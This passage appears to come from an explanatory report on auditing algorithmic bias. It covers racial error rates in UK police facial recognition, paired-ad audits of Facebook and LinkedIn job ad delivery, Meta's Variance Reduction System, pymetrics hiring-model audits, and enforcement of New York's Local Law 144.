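| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

The size of the bias depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.80, Black women had false matches about 100 times as often as white women, whose rate was 0.1%. That ratio is imprecise because the standard error of the white women's rate was as large as the rate. At 0.70, the ratio was about five, but far more searches produced false matches. At 0.90, there were no false matches, but the software missed 13% of true matches for Black people, 9% for white people and 2% for Asian people.

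In the trade publication Biometric Update, *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* notes that Cognitec released the tested version, 5.5, in 2020 and had since reached version 5.9. The laboratory tested version 5.5 because the police were still using it. The result may be an unfair measure of Cognitec's current product, but it is the relevant one for people in the police database.

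Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the National Police Chiefs' Council raised the match threshold but reversed the decision the following month, after forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that produced a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Outsiders can't tell how many of the lost matches were correct. In the laboratory, even a threshold of 0.90 eliminated few true matches, so the much larger drop in practice must reflect fewer false matches, poorer images or both.

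The Home Office and the council refused to tell the two journalists the current threshold. But the Home Office disclosed that at the threshold police use, the algorithm found the true match in over 99% of the laboratory's searches for people in the database. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 or lower, where the racial gap in false matches is clear.

The person harmed by a false match is someone in the database, whom the police may then investigate. That person usually belongs to the same group as the person in the probe image, so the groups harmed depend partly on whom the police search for. When the National Physical Laboratory gave all six groups equal weight, Black women made up 37% of the top false candidates at a threshold of 0.70. When it weighted the searches to match national arrest figures, their share fell to 9%, while that of white men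 rose from 4% to 29%. The laboratory concluded that the choice of probe images can matter more than the algorithm's bias. The bias still remained with the arrest weighting, since Black people accounted for about 10% of the arrests but 25% of the false candidates.

A laboratory test can't show whom officers choose to scan. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026), citing figures published by the Guardian, gives an example from a different system, in which officers photograph people with a phone. People from ethnic minorities were 24% of the 271 people scanned in 2025, compared with 11% of those arrested in the area and 7% of its population.

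The laboratory's error rates also differ from those in everyday policing. Its photographs were in focus and showed the whole face, and its database was about a hundredth the size of the real one. A poor image can prevent a correct match, whether it is the photograph being searched for or the one in the database. Biometric Update's *Poor quality images hold Scottish police facial recognition matches to 2%* reports that Scottish inspectors found a "sizeable portion" of custody photographs from 2019 to 2024 unusable for face recognition.

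The test also did not cover human review, which the Home Office relied on as the main safeguard. A trained operator and then an investigating officer must check each possible match and look for other evidence. Grother and colleagues had already cited evidence that people are often poor at comparing faces and that their ability varies widely. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), police inspectors reported in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and some did too little to corroborate it. The inspectors also found users searching with images that were blurred or contained several faces.

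No one knows how many people these failures have harmed. Wilding and Boffey found that, by November 2025, police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, but no figures exist for how many people they questioned because of a false match.

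## How did buying ads expose skewed ad delivery?

An auditor who buys an ad on a platform chooses who may see it (targeting), but the platform decides which of those people actually do (delivery). By buying ads, researchers showed that Facebook delivered job ads differently to men and women even when neither the targeting nor the qualifications for the jobs explained the difference. They later used the same method to check the system that Facebook's owner, Meta, built to reduce such differences.

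### Separating the platform from the market

Each time someone opens Facebook or LinkedIn, the platform runs an auction among the advertisers who want to reach that person. The winner depends partly on the bids and partly on the platform's prediction of how the person will respond to each ad. An ad may therefore reach few women because the advertiser excluded them, few were online, rival advertisers paid more to reach them, or the platform predicted that they would not click.

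Two early audits of Google found disparities but could not show what caused them. In 2013 Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names given mainly to Black babies were more likely to bring up ads suggesting an arrest record than searches for names given mainly to white babies. In 2015 Amit Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts with a female profile received fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Both audits examined ads that other companies had bought. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that neither audit could separate the effect of Google's algorithm from competition between advertisers or the activity of users.

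Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought different Facebook ads and ran them at the same time for the same audience, balanced by gender and race. Such ads face the same competing ads and the same mix of people online, so a difference in who sees them points to how the platform handles their content. Facebook delivered ads for jobs such as lumberjack and taxi driver to audiences skewed by gender and race. It also showed ads for homes for sale more often to white users and ads for rentals more often to minority users, according to MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's ad algorithms are still excluding women from seeing jobs*. The advertiser's budget also affected who saw the ads, so content alone does not explain the skew of any single ad.

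This kind of skew in job ads does not prove unlawful discrimination. Title VII, the US law against employment discrimination, lets employers advertise a preference based on genuine qualifications for the job, and it is unclear whether the law covers advertising platforms. If it does, Facebook could argue that it showed the lumberjack ad mostly to men because more men were qualified.

### Two delivery jobs and one audience

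Imana, Korolova and Heidemann designed their audit to rule out that defence. They advertised pairs of jobs that required much the same qualifications but had different gender balances. Their clearest pair was driving for Domino's, a pizza chain, and for Instacart, a grocery delivery service. They cited figures showing that 98% of Domino's drivers were men and more than half of Instacart's were women. If ad delivery depended only on qualifications, the two ads should reach the same proportion of women, but if the platform had learned from past patterns in who does such jobs, the Instacart ad should reach a higher proportion.

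The Domino's figure came from a British pay report, but the ads ran in North Carolina, so the prediction is less certain. A gap between the two ads would still need an explanation, whatever the make-up of the local workforce.

Facebook reported the gender of the people who saw an ad, but LinkedIn reported only their county. To infer gender from county on LinkedIn, the researchers used North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's gender. They divided the state's counties into two halves, then uploaded the names of men from one half and women from the other. If LinkedIn reported an impression (one display of an ad) in a county from the first half, a man had seen it. In some trials they swapped the halves so that they would not mistake a regional difference for a gender difference. LinkedIn matched about 12% of the names to accounts.

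The researchers ran the two ads in each pair at the same time for up to a day, with a budget of $50 per ad. The ads used neutral wording and a company logo or a picture of an office, and each linked to a real job opening. The researchers asked both platforms to find people likely to respond, as an employer probably would. In February 2021 they ran three pairs on three audiences each, for nine trials per platform.

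To judge whether chance could explain a gap, they used a Z-test:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[s(1 − s)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

s₁ and s₂ are women's shares of the impressions for the two ads, s is women's share for both ads combined, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of impressions for each ad. The denominator is the typical size of the gap chance alone would produce. If a platform delivered both ads alike, Z would be more than 1.96 away from zero only about one time in twenty.

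In one LinkedIn trial, researchers could infer the viewer's gender for 426 impressions of the Instacart ad, and 232 of those (54.5%) went to women. For the Domino's ad, 233 of 474 (49.2%) did. The gap of 5.3 percentage points has a Z-score of 1.59, so chance could plausibly explain it.

| Pair of jobs | Women in comparable jobs | Trials with significant skew, Facebook | Trials with significant skew, LinkedIn |
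|---|---|---|---|
| Driver, Domino's and Instacart | 2% and over 50% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Software engineer, Nvidia and Netflix | 19% (all staff) and 35% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Sales associate, car dealer and jeweller | 18% and 62% | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

On Facebook, the skew matched the existing workforces in every pair. In the sales trials, Facebook's Z-scores were 11 or more, while LinkedIn's were between 1.54 and 2.15. The test assumes that impressions are independent, but one person may see an ad several times, and only the platform can check this. Even if everyone had seen each ad four times, which would roughly halve Z, Facebook's scores would still be far above the threshold.

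An employer who asks for an ad to be shown to likely applicants might bear some responsibility for a skewed audience. The researchers therefore repeated the Facebook trials, this time asking for the ads to be shown to as many people as possible. The gaps shrank, but seven of the nine trials still showed a significant skew. This suggests that the advertiser's choice of goal can make the skew worse but does not create all of it.

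Piotr Sapieżyński, who worked on the 2019 audit but not this one, told MIT Technology Review that selling cars and selling jewellery could conceivably require different qualifications, but that delivering pizza and delivering groceries hardly do. Facebook replied that its system uses many signals to show people the ads that will interest them most. The audit controlled for qualifications but not for interest, so it does not refute Facebook's explanation. A platform that predicts interest from past clicks could produce the same skew as one that uses gender explicitly. The researchers could not tell which Facebook was doing without knowing what information its model used.

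### Why LinkedIn's result is inconclusive

LinkedIn's result is much weaker evidence of fairness than Facebook's is of skew. In the Domino's and Instacart trial above, a gap had to exceed about 6.5 percentage points to be statistically significant, so the test would usually have missed a real skew of three or four points.

The samples were so small partly because LinkedIn, to protect privacy, does not report impressions in counties where two or fewer people saw an ad. These impressions made up 31% to 44% of the total for the one audience whose breakdown the researchers published. They reasoned that the missing impressions did not distort the gender mix much, but could not check this.

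One of LinkedIn's nine trials did narrowly cross the threshold. With nine independent tests, chance alone would produce at least one such result about 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹), so this one is weak evidence by itself. The paper is also inconsistent about the direction of the skew. It describes the result as the opposite of what the researchers expected, but adds that the jeweller's ad reached more women, as they had expected.

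The paired design also misses skew that affects both ads equally. Suppose half the people online are women, and a platform shows both driving-job ads to audiences that are 40% female. The two audiences have the same gender mix, so the platform passes, even though women are underrepresented in both. To detect this, an auditor would need to know the gender mix of the people online at the time, which only the platform records.

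The trials also left out race, age and ads that employers target by profession. More trials would narrow the uncertainty, but this audit alone cost nearly $5,000 in ads and took several months of preparation.

### Meta's settlement

In a separate case over housing ads, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development charged Facebook with discrimination in March 2019, about a week before Ali and colleagues published their findings. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta and settled the same day. It was the Justice Department's first case against algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty, and denied wrongdoing.

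Under the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta stopped offering housing advertisers a tool for finding people similar to their existing customers. It also agreed to build a Variance Reduction System (VRS) to make the audience that saw a housing ad more closely match the audience eligible to see it.

The eligible audience consists of everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen at least one ad of any kind on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. Each person counts in proportion to the number of ads they saw, so frequent users weigh more. A group's eligible ratio is its share of this weighted audience, and its delivery ratio is its share of the ad's impressions. Despite its name, the settlement's variance is not the statistical quantity. It is half the sum, over all groups, of the gaps between the two ratios:

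Variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women, but men get 40% of the impressions and women get 60%. The variance is ½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%, which means Meta would have to shift a tenth of the impressions from women to men to match the eligible audience. For race, the sum covers four groups: white, Hispanic, African American and other.

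Meta does not have to keep every ad below a fixed variance. Its targets are for coverage, the percentage of housing ads that stay within 10% or 5%. The targets rose in stages during 2023 and then stayed constant. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by the consulting firm that reviews Meta's compliance, compares the final targets with Meta's results for May to August 2024:

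| Variance limit | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, over 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Gender, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, and its results had improved since Guidehouse's first review in 2023, when only 56.7% of ads with over 1,000 impressions had a racial variance within 5%. But in 2024, one in seven ads with that many impressions still had a racial variance above 10%.

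The VRS changes delivery by changing bids. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, describe how Meta ranks the ads competing for a user:

Total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the user will do what the advertiser wants, such as clicking. An ad with a bid of $10 and a quality score worth $0.05 has a total value of $0.25 for a user with an action rate of 2%, and $0.15 for a user with a rate of 1%. If the second user belongs to a group that has seen too little of the ad, the VRS can raise the bid. A bid of $20 would bring the ad's total value for that user to $0.25.

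The system periodically measures an ad's variance while the ad runs. A machine-learning model then uses the latest measurement and a numerical summary of each user to raise or lower the bid for that user. The model does not receive the user's race or gender.

### What the paid reviewer checks

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer and pays its fees, and the Justice Department consented to the choice. For each housing ad, Guidehouse gets Meta's counts of potential and actual impressions by group. It recalculates the variance and coverage from those counts, and in 2024 its results matched Meta's exactly. The match confirms Meta's arithmetic but not the accuracy of the counts.

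Guidehouse checked more than the arithmetic. It created 10 million fictional users and 10,000 fictional housing ads, had Meta run its procedures for sampling users and estimating race on them, and compared Meta's output with its own. It also examined ads for which Meta's data were inconsistent or the sample of eligible users was too small. When Guidehouse counted all of these ads as failures, coverage for race at the 10% limit fell only from 83.8% to 83.0%, still above the target.

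The review is narrow mainly because the settlement's measures are narrow. Guidehouse may ask Meta for more information only if it is necessary to verify the agreed measures, and a court can resolve disputes about these requests. Imana, Shen and colleagues identify three outcomes that those measures allow.

Variance is calculated from the number of impressions, not the number of people reached. If the eligible audience is half men and half women, an ad shown once to each of 100 men and 100 times to one woman has a variance of zero.

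Coverage counts every ad equally, however many people see it. The researchers illustrated the effect with nearly 33,000 political ads that had 1.3 billion impressions in total. A platform that had to cover 81% of those ads could leave out the 19% with the most impressions, which accounted for 79% of the total. The researchers did not show that Meta does this, but Guidehouse's published coverage figures cannot rule it out.

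The settlement also lets Meta equalise delivery by showing an ad to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other group. Guidehouse receives no data on costs or on how many different people an ad reached, so it cannot tell whether Meta is doing this.

### Testing the system from outside

Imana, Shen and colleagues therefore bought ads to see what the VRS did. They ran each ad twice, once with a housing label, which turns the VRS on, and once without. An advertiser must label real housing ads, so they instead ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and financial services. They chose the hair product and golf ads because they expected Meta to deliver them mainly to Black women and white men, respectively.

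Each ad ran for 24 hours on a $20 budget and received about 1,500 impressions. The researchers inferred race from location, much as the 2021 audit had inferred gender on LinkedIn. Six ads, three audiences, and separate tests for race and gender made 36 pairs.

Without the VRS, racial variance was above 10% in all 18 race tests. With it, variance fell below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Gender variance could not fall as much because it was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests without the VRS.

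This result is partly circular. Meta does not disclose the eligible ratios, so the researchers estimated them by averaging the delivery of the ads that had the VRS on, and those ads were bound to look close to their own average. But a separate estimate supports those averages. Meta gives advertisers a rough count of how many uploaded names match real accounts, and by that count the audiences were 43% Black and 45% male, compared with averages of 42% and 45%.

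The VRS also made the ads less efficient. On average, ads with the housing label reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per 1,000 people reached. In four of the six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less, so the disparity shrank without any gain for the group that had been seeing less of it.

These figures are less reliable than those of a simultaneous paired test. The researchers showed the two versions of each ad to different audiences to keep the ads from bidding against each other, so competition from other advertisers may have differed. They also had to assume that the housing label changed nothing except the VRS.

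To test whether fairer delivery has to cost more, the researchers split the $20 into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black men, Black women, white men and white women. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than the VRS did, at a lower cost per person. The extra cost of the VRS therefore seems to come from Meta's design rather than from balancing delivery. Few advertisers know the race of their audience, but Meta could split the budget for them using the estimates it already makes for the VRS. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025) proposes a different remedy: asking users what ads about economic opportunities they want instead of relying on the platform's judgement of relevance.

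Meta announced plans to extend the VRS beyond housing in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), and later applied it to employment and credit ads. The official reviewer does not cover this voluntary extension, but the experiment also tested it by running the hair product ad with each label. Black users received 60–65% of the impressions without a label, 55–60% with an employment or credit label, and 43–44% with a housing label. Variance stayed above 10% with the employment and credit labels. The test used only one ad and three audiences, but it suggests that the VRS has a much weaker effect where Meta has no legal target to meet.

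### What stayed hidden

Neither advertisers nor the researchers could see the bids that Meta placed for advertisers, the size of the VRS adjustments or the predicted action rates, so the researchers could measure a higher cost but not trace it to particular bids. They also knew little about the numerical summary of each user that the model receives. The model isn't given race or gender directly, but the researchers could not tell how closely the summary tracks them.

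The accuracy of the demographic data is uncertain too. Meta takes gender from users' profiles and omits people who have not given it. It estimates race from surnames and postal areas, and assigns a person to a group if the probability is at least 50%. Guidehouse found that variance and coverage were sensitive to this cutoff, but accepted it as standard practice. Its test with invented users showed that Meta applied the method correctly, but did not show how accurately the method identifies the race of real users.

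Meta also adds random noise to the counts to protect privacy, so an outsider who measured a different variance could not easily tell whether the noise or an error caused the difference. Imana, Shen and colleagues write that Meta had not disclosed the strength of the noise to the public or to the reviewer. Guidehouse, however, notes that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department on the targets defines the strength of the noise.

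### After the settlement

Court oversight was due to end on June 27, 2026, and the docket showed no early termination as of November 2025. But the Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists no review after the fifth, which covered the period to August 2024. Five more reporting periods should have ended before the settlement did.

It is unclear whether Meta still runs the VRS. Advertisers must still label housing, employment and financial ads and use limited targeting, according to *Special Ad Category Self-Identification*, a record by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas (2026) found only trivial changes to Meta's page on these ads between June 28 and August 1. But the labels and targeting limits predate the VRS, so Meta could switch it off and still require them. Outsiders could check by repeating the experiment with and without the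 housing label. The original 36 pairs of ads cost about $1,440, at $20 an ad.

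## Why did hiring tools pass their audits and still disadvantage some groups?

Hiring tools passed their audits mainly because auditors averaged results over many jobs, or examined the software without following what happened to applicants. The best-documented case is pymetrics, whose software screened applicants for at least 156 employers. One review that the company funded and another by its own researchers found no sign of adverse impact. But independent researchers who analysed the company's records one position at a time found adverse impact against Black applicants in about a tenth of the positions they could test.

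### Games instead of résumés

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) describes how pymetrics decided which job applicants to recommend to its clients. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as altruism, processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the job from that of random people in its database. The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those who scored above 0.5. The average position attracted 2,404 applications, so employers were unlikely to consider applicants without a recommendation.

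Paired tests that change the name on a résumé work on language models that screen résumés, but the pymetrics models received only gameplay, so there was no name to change. Such a model may still disadvantage a group whose members tend to play differently from the current staff. To check for this, an auditor needs real applicants' scores by group, and the company held those records.

### Two reviews that found nothing wrong

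In 2021 Christo Wilson and other outside researchers, funded by pymetrics, inspected seven of the company's models. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the researchers found that pymetrics had constrained these models during training to avoid adverse impact. They had more access than an outside-only auditor would, but they examined how the company built its models, not how applicants fared afterwards. A model can pass on its training data and fail in use if the people who apply differ from the people in the data. The review covered only seven models, compared with 555 in the later dataset, and did not include any real hiring rounds.

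The company's own researchers later combined all applications, whatever the job or employer, and compared the selection rates of many demographic groups. They found no difference large enough to prompt scrutiny under US standards. Bommasani and colleagues got a similar result when they pooled about 4.2 million applications from December 2018 to December 2022. Among applicants who had stated their race, the models recommended 58.3% of white, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.525 / 0.583, or 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The company already had all the records it needed for a finer analysis but had not done one.

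### How pooling hides a disparity

Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs, and equal numbers of people from two groups apply for each:

| | Group 1 selected | Group 2 selected | Impact ratio for group 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 540 of 900 (60%) | 540 of 900 (60%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 30 of 100 (30%) | 60 of 100 (60%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs | 570 of 1,000 (57%) | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 0.95 |

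In job B, people from group 1 are half as likely to be selected as people from group 2. But only a tenth of the applicants want job B, so the pooled ratio is 0.95. Pooling also makes the disparity statistically insignificant. With the Z-test that Imana and colleagues used on job ads, the gap in job B has a Z-score of about 4.3, which would almost never occur by chance. The pooled gap has a Z-score of 1.4, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96.

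When an audit pools results across jobs, disparities in opposite directions can cancel out. Bommasani and colleagues describe a tool that recommends only men as doctors and only women as nurses, but recommends both groups at the same overall rate. Pooling can also create a disparity that exists in no single job. If both groups have the same chance in each job, but one group applies more often for the job where most applicants are rejected, that group will have a lower pooled selection rate. US guidelines on employee selection avoid both errors by assessing each job separately.

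### The same records, one position at a time

The dataset covered 1,746 positions. Bommasani and colleagues tested only those with at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 positions in the analysis of Black applicants. They counted a position as showing adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Because they ran hundreds of tests, they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings to 5%.

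| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 |
| Adverse impact before the correction | 136 (17.6%) | 75 (8.5%) |
| Adverse impact after the correction | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| The group's applications that went to those positions | 39,986 (25.9%) | 115,317 (14.7%) |
| Extra recommendations at the most selected group's rate | 11,513 | 29,320 |

The 82 positions made up about a tenth of those tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. Even a partial breakdown can hide such cases. In management jobs, the combined impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, yet 5 of the 34 positions showed adverse impact. Gender disparities were much rarer, with 17 positions showing adverse impact against women and one against men.

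About 60% of applicants had not stated their race. The researchers think they therefore undercounted the harm, partly because positions with too few applicants of known race dropped out of the analysis. That is plausible for the total, but the ratio for any one position could be too high or too low if people who state their race score differently from people who don't.

Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but it does not prove illegal discrimination. The researchers had no measure of how well the models picked good employees and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also did not know whom the employers hired.

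Outsiders needed both the company's records and a finer analysis to get this result. Under the data agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information from a draft but could not veto publication. The agreement also barred the researchers from passing on the data and required them to delete it when their access ended, on December 31, 2025. So nobody can check their work from public files, whereas Barenstein could do that with ProPublica's data and found the error in it.

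### Rejection by every employer

Because the records covered many employers, Bommasani and colleagues could also measure how often the same person was rejected everywhere they applied. An audit of a single employer, however detailed, cannot measure this.

On average, the models rejected 41.8% of applications. If every position had that rate and the decisions were independent, about 3% (0.418⁴) of people who applied for four positions would get no recommendation, but 10% did. The researchers used a more careful baseline, based on each position's own rate, and still found more people with no recommendation than independence would predict, however many applications people made. They emphasise that 4% of people who applied for ten positions got no recommendation, but that is only about 21 of 522 people. The result for four applications is much more reliable because it covers more than 35,000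 people.

A plausible cause of the excess is that the company reused each person's game results for 330 days, so different models scored the same performance. 42 models were also used for positions at more than one company. When the researchers ran the same test on the fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters had sent to 108 companies, the rejections were consistent with independent decisions.

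Some of the rejected applicants may have been poor candidates for the jobs they chose, and the researchers could not check this. But pymetrics could rerun its models to show how applicants would have fared elsewhere. It scored 939 applicants with 495 models, and at least 52 models recommended each applicant. An applicant who chose plausible jobs would need to apply for about 25 positions to have a 99.9% chance of at least one recommendation, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

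### New York's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor examine it every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women.

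The law sets no minimum ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city's rules also let the auditor decide how to get access to the algorithm and what evidence to collect, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out. The software usually belongs to a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor can normally inspect the training data.

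*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covers 116 audits published by early November 2024 and gives several reasons to distrust the ratios in them. One is that an auditor may pool data from several employers and different kinds of job, and an employer could in theory rely on an audit that includes none of its own applicants. In 62% of the audits, Gerchick and colleagues could not identify the job in question. Readers of those audits can't break down the pooled figures, so they would need the underlying records to do the finer analysis that exposed the disparities at pymetrics.

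If a tool gives scores, the auditor reports the share of each group that scored above the median. The employer may use the scores quite differently. If an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants, two groups can have equal shares above the median but very different chances of an interview. Some auditors also used invented data, which the rules allow when there are too few real applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found audits based on scores from a random-number function, which can't show anything about how real applicants fare.

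Missing information about applicants makes the ratios more uncertain still. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate:

selected / (applied + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + x) / (applied + x)

Here "selected" and "applied" count the people known to belong to the group, and x is the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Suppose a tool selects 60% of white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black. The impact ratio is 0.50 / 0.60, or 0.83. Another 20 applicants did not state their race. If all 20 were Black, the true ratio would be (50 / 120) / 0.60, or 0.69, if the tool rejected them all, and (70 / 120) / 0.60, or 0.97, if it selected them all.

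If everyone with missing demographic data belonged to the same group, 70% of the published ratios for which the calculation was possible could really be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants had the same demographic mix as the rest, the share fell to 28%. Even the auditors lacked the records needed to resolve this uncertainty.

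### Why few published audits need not mean few violations

In autumn 2023, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search for the documents the law requires, as a job seeker might. Their paper, *Null Compliance*, reports that 18 of 391 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. Most of the employers had hired graduates of Cornell University, so the sample leaned towards professional jobs.

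Many of the roughly 95% of these employers that published nothing may have had no legal duty to publish. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. Two companies with identical software can therefore have different duties. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet this definition, and an outsider can't tell which of them have to publish.

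Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer that has not published an audit may have no such tool, consider its tool exempt, still be waiting for an auditor, or have an audit it prefers not to publish. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York.

The same gap in the record makes the published results hard to interpret. Wright and colleagues found 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. That could mean that the tools were fair or that employers were more likely to publish favorable audits. Suppose employers audit 100 tools and 40 have a ratio below 0.8. If they publish 30 of the 60 good results and 2 of the 40 bad ones, only 6% of the published audits show a ratio below 0.8, compared with 40% of all the audits.

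There is some evidence that employers withhold audits with bad results. In interviews for a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate the four-fifths rule. One employer withdrew an audit with low ratios before the students began their search, although it may have stopped using the tool in New York. Employers have a motive to withhold bad results, because a low ratio could help someone sue them for discrimination. The penalty for a single violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

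Gerchick and colleagues later found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of their 116 audits. This is consistent with the earlier figure of nine in 386, since an audit contains many ratios and one low ratio is enough to count. Still, the public record is worse than the earlier figure suggests. We can't tell from either count how common violations are among all the tools in use. Measuring that would require records of which employers use which tools, as well as the audits that employers have not published.

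The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law and is better placed than researchers to seek those records. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the New York State Comptroller later concluded that the law does allow proactive enforcement. In a December 2025 audit of the law's first two years, the Comptroller called the department's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper, 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department.

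The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the independence of the hiring tool's auditor and the data used. Both had the published documents, so the difference came mainly from how closely they analyzed them. The department had not used its own formal procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

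The check was also too narrow to measure compliance across the city. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that all 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the sample excluded employers that had published none. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and has an interest in stricter enforcement, but their account of the sample doesn't make the department's record look worse than the Comptroller's own figures do.

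The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak reassurance, because the department relies on complaints to find violations and the complaints people try to make rarely reach it. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full, but declined to create another way of finding violations or to study why it receives so few complaints.

The department may be changing its approach. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes more aggressive enforcement under the new commissioner, Sam Levine, with more staff and a new data analysis division. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

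### Near-parity in Barcelona

An audit can also miss a disparity if it examines only the software. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) followed candidates through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, a city agency that matches job seekers with employers. An analyst there turns a vacancy into search terms, runs a search on the commercial platform TalentClue, reviews the profiles it returns and sends the employer a shortlist. The audit used about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022, each pairing a candidate with a vacancy.

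Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. If both shares describe the same pool, employers hired women at about 0.93 times the rate for men. Larger gaps appeared when Galdón-Clavell divided the shortlisting results by salary and contract:

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Impact ratio for women |
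|---|---|---|---|
| Under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women competed as well as men for part-time and low-paid work, but worse for full-time and better-paid work. To find this, Galdón-Clavell needed the agency's records, an audit scope that included the analysts' decisions, and a more detailed breakdown of the results.

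The overall figures are harder to compare with the gaps here than in the pooling example, because the near-parity is in hiring and the gaps are in shortlisting, an earlier stage. The hiring figures are also less reliable, because the agency did not systematically collect outcomes after shortlisting. Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of the kind New York requires would have cleared the system, but she did not carry one out, and it would have covered the tool's own selections rather than final hires.

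An audit's result also depends on when it is done. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates shrank from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. Over the same period, the overall shortlisting rate fell from about 18% to 9%, so part of the narrowing may be due to tougher competition for everyone.

The European Union funded the Barcelona audit, but Galdón-Clavell's firm could profit from the audit's main recommendation, that organisations should monitor hiring systems continuously with support from outside evaluators. She founded and runs Eticas, an auditing firm. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) describes software that Eticas has built to help employers comply with Local Law 144.

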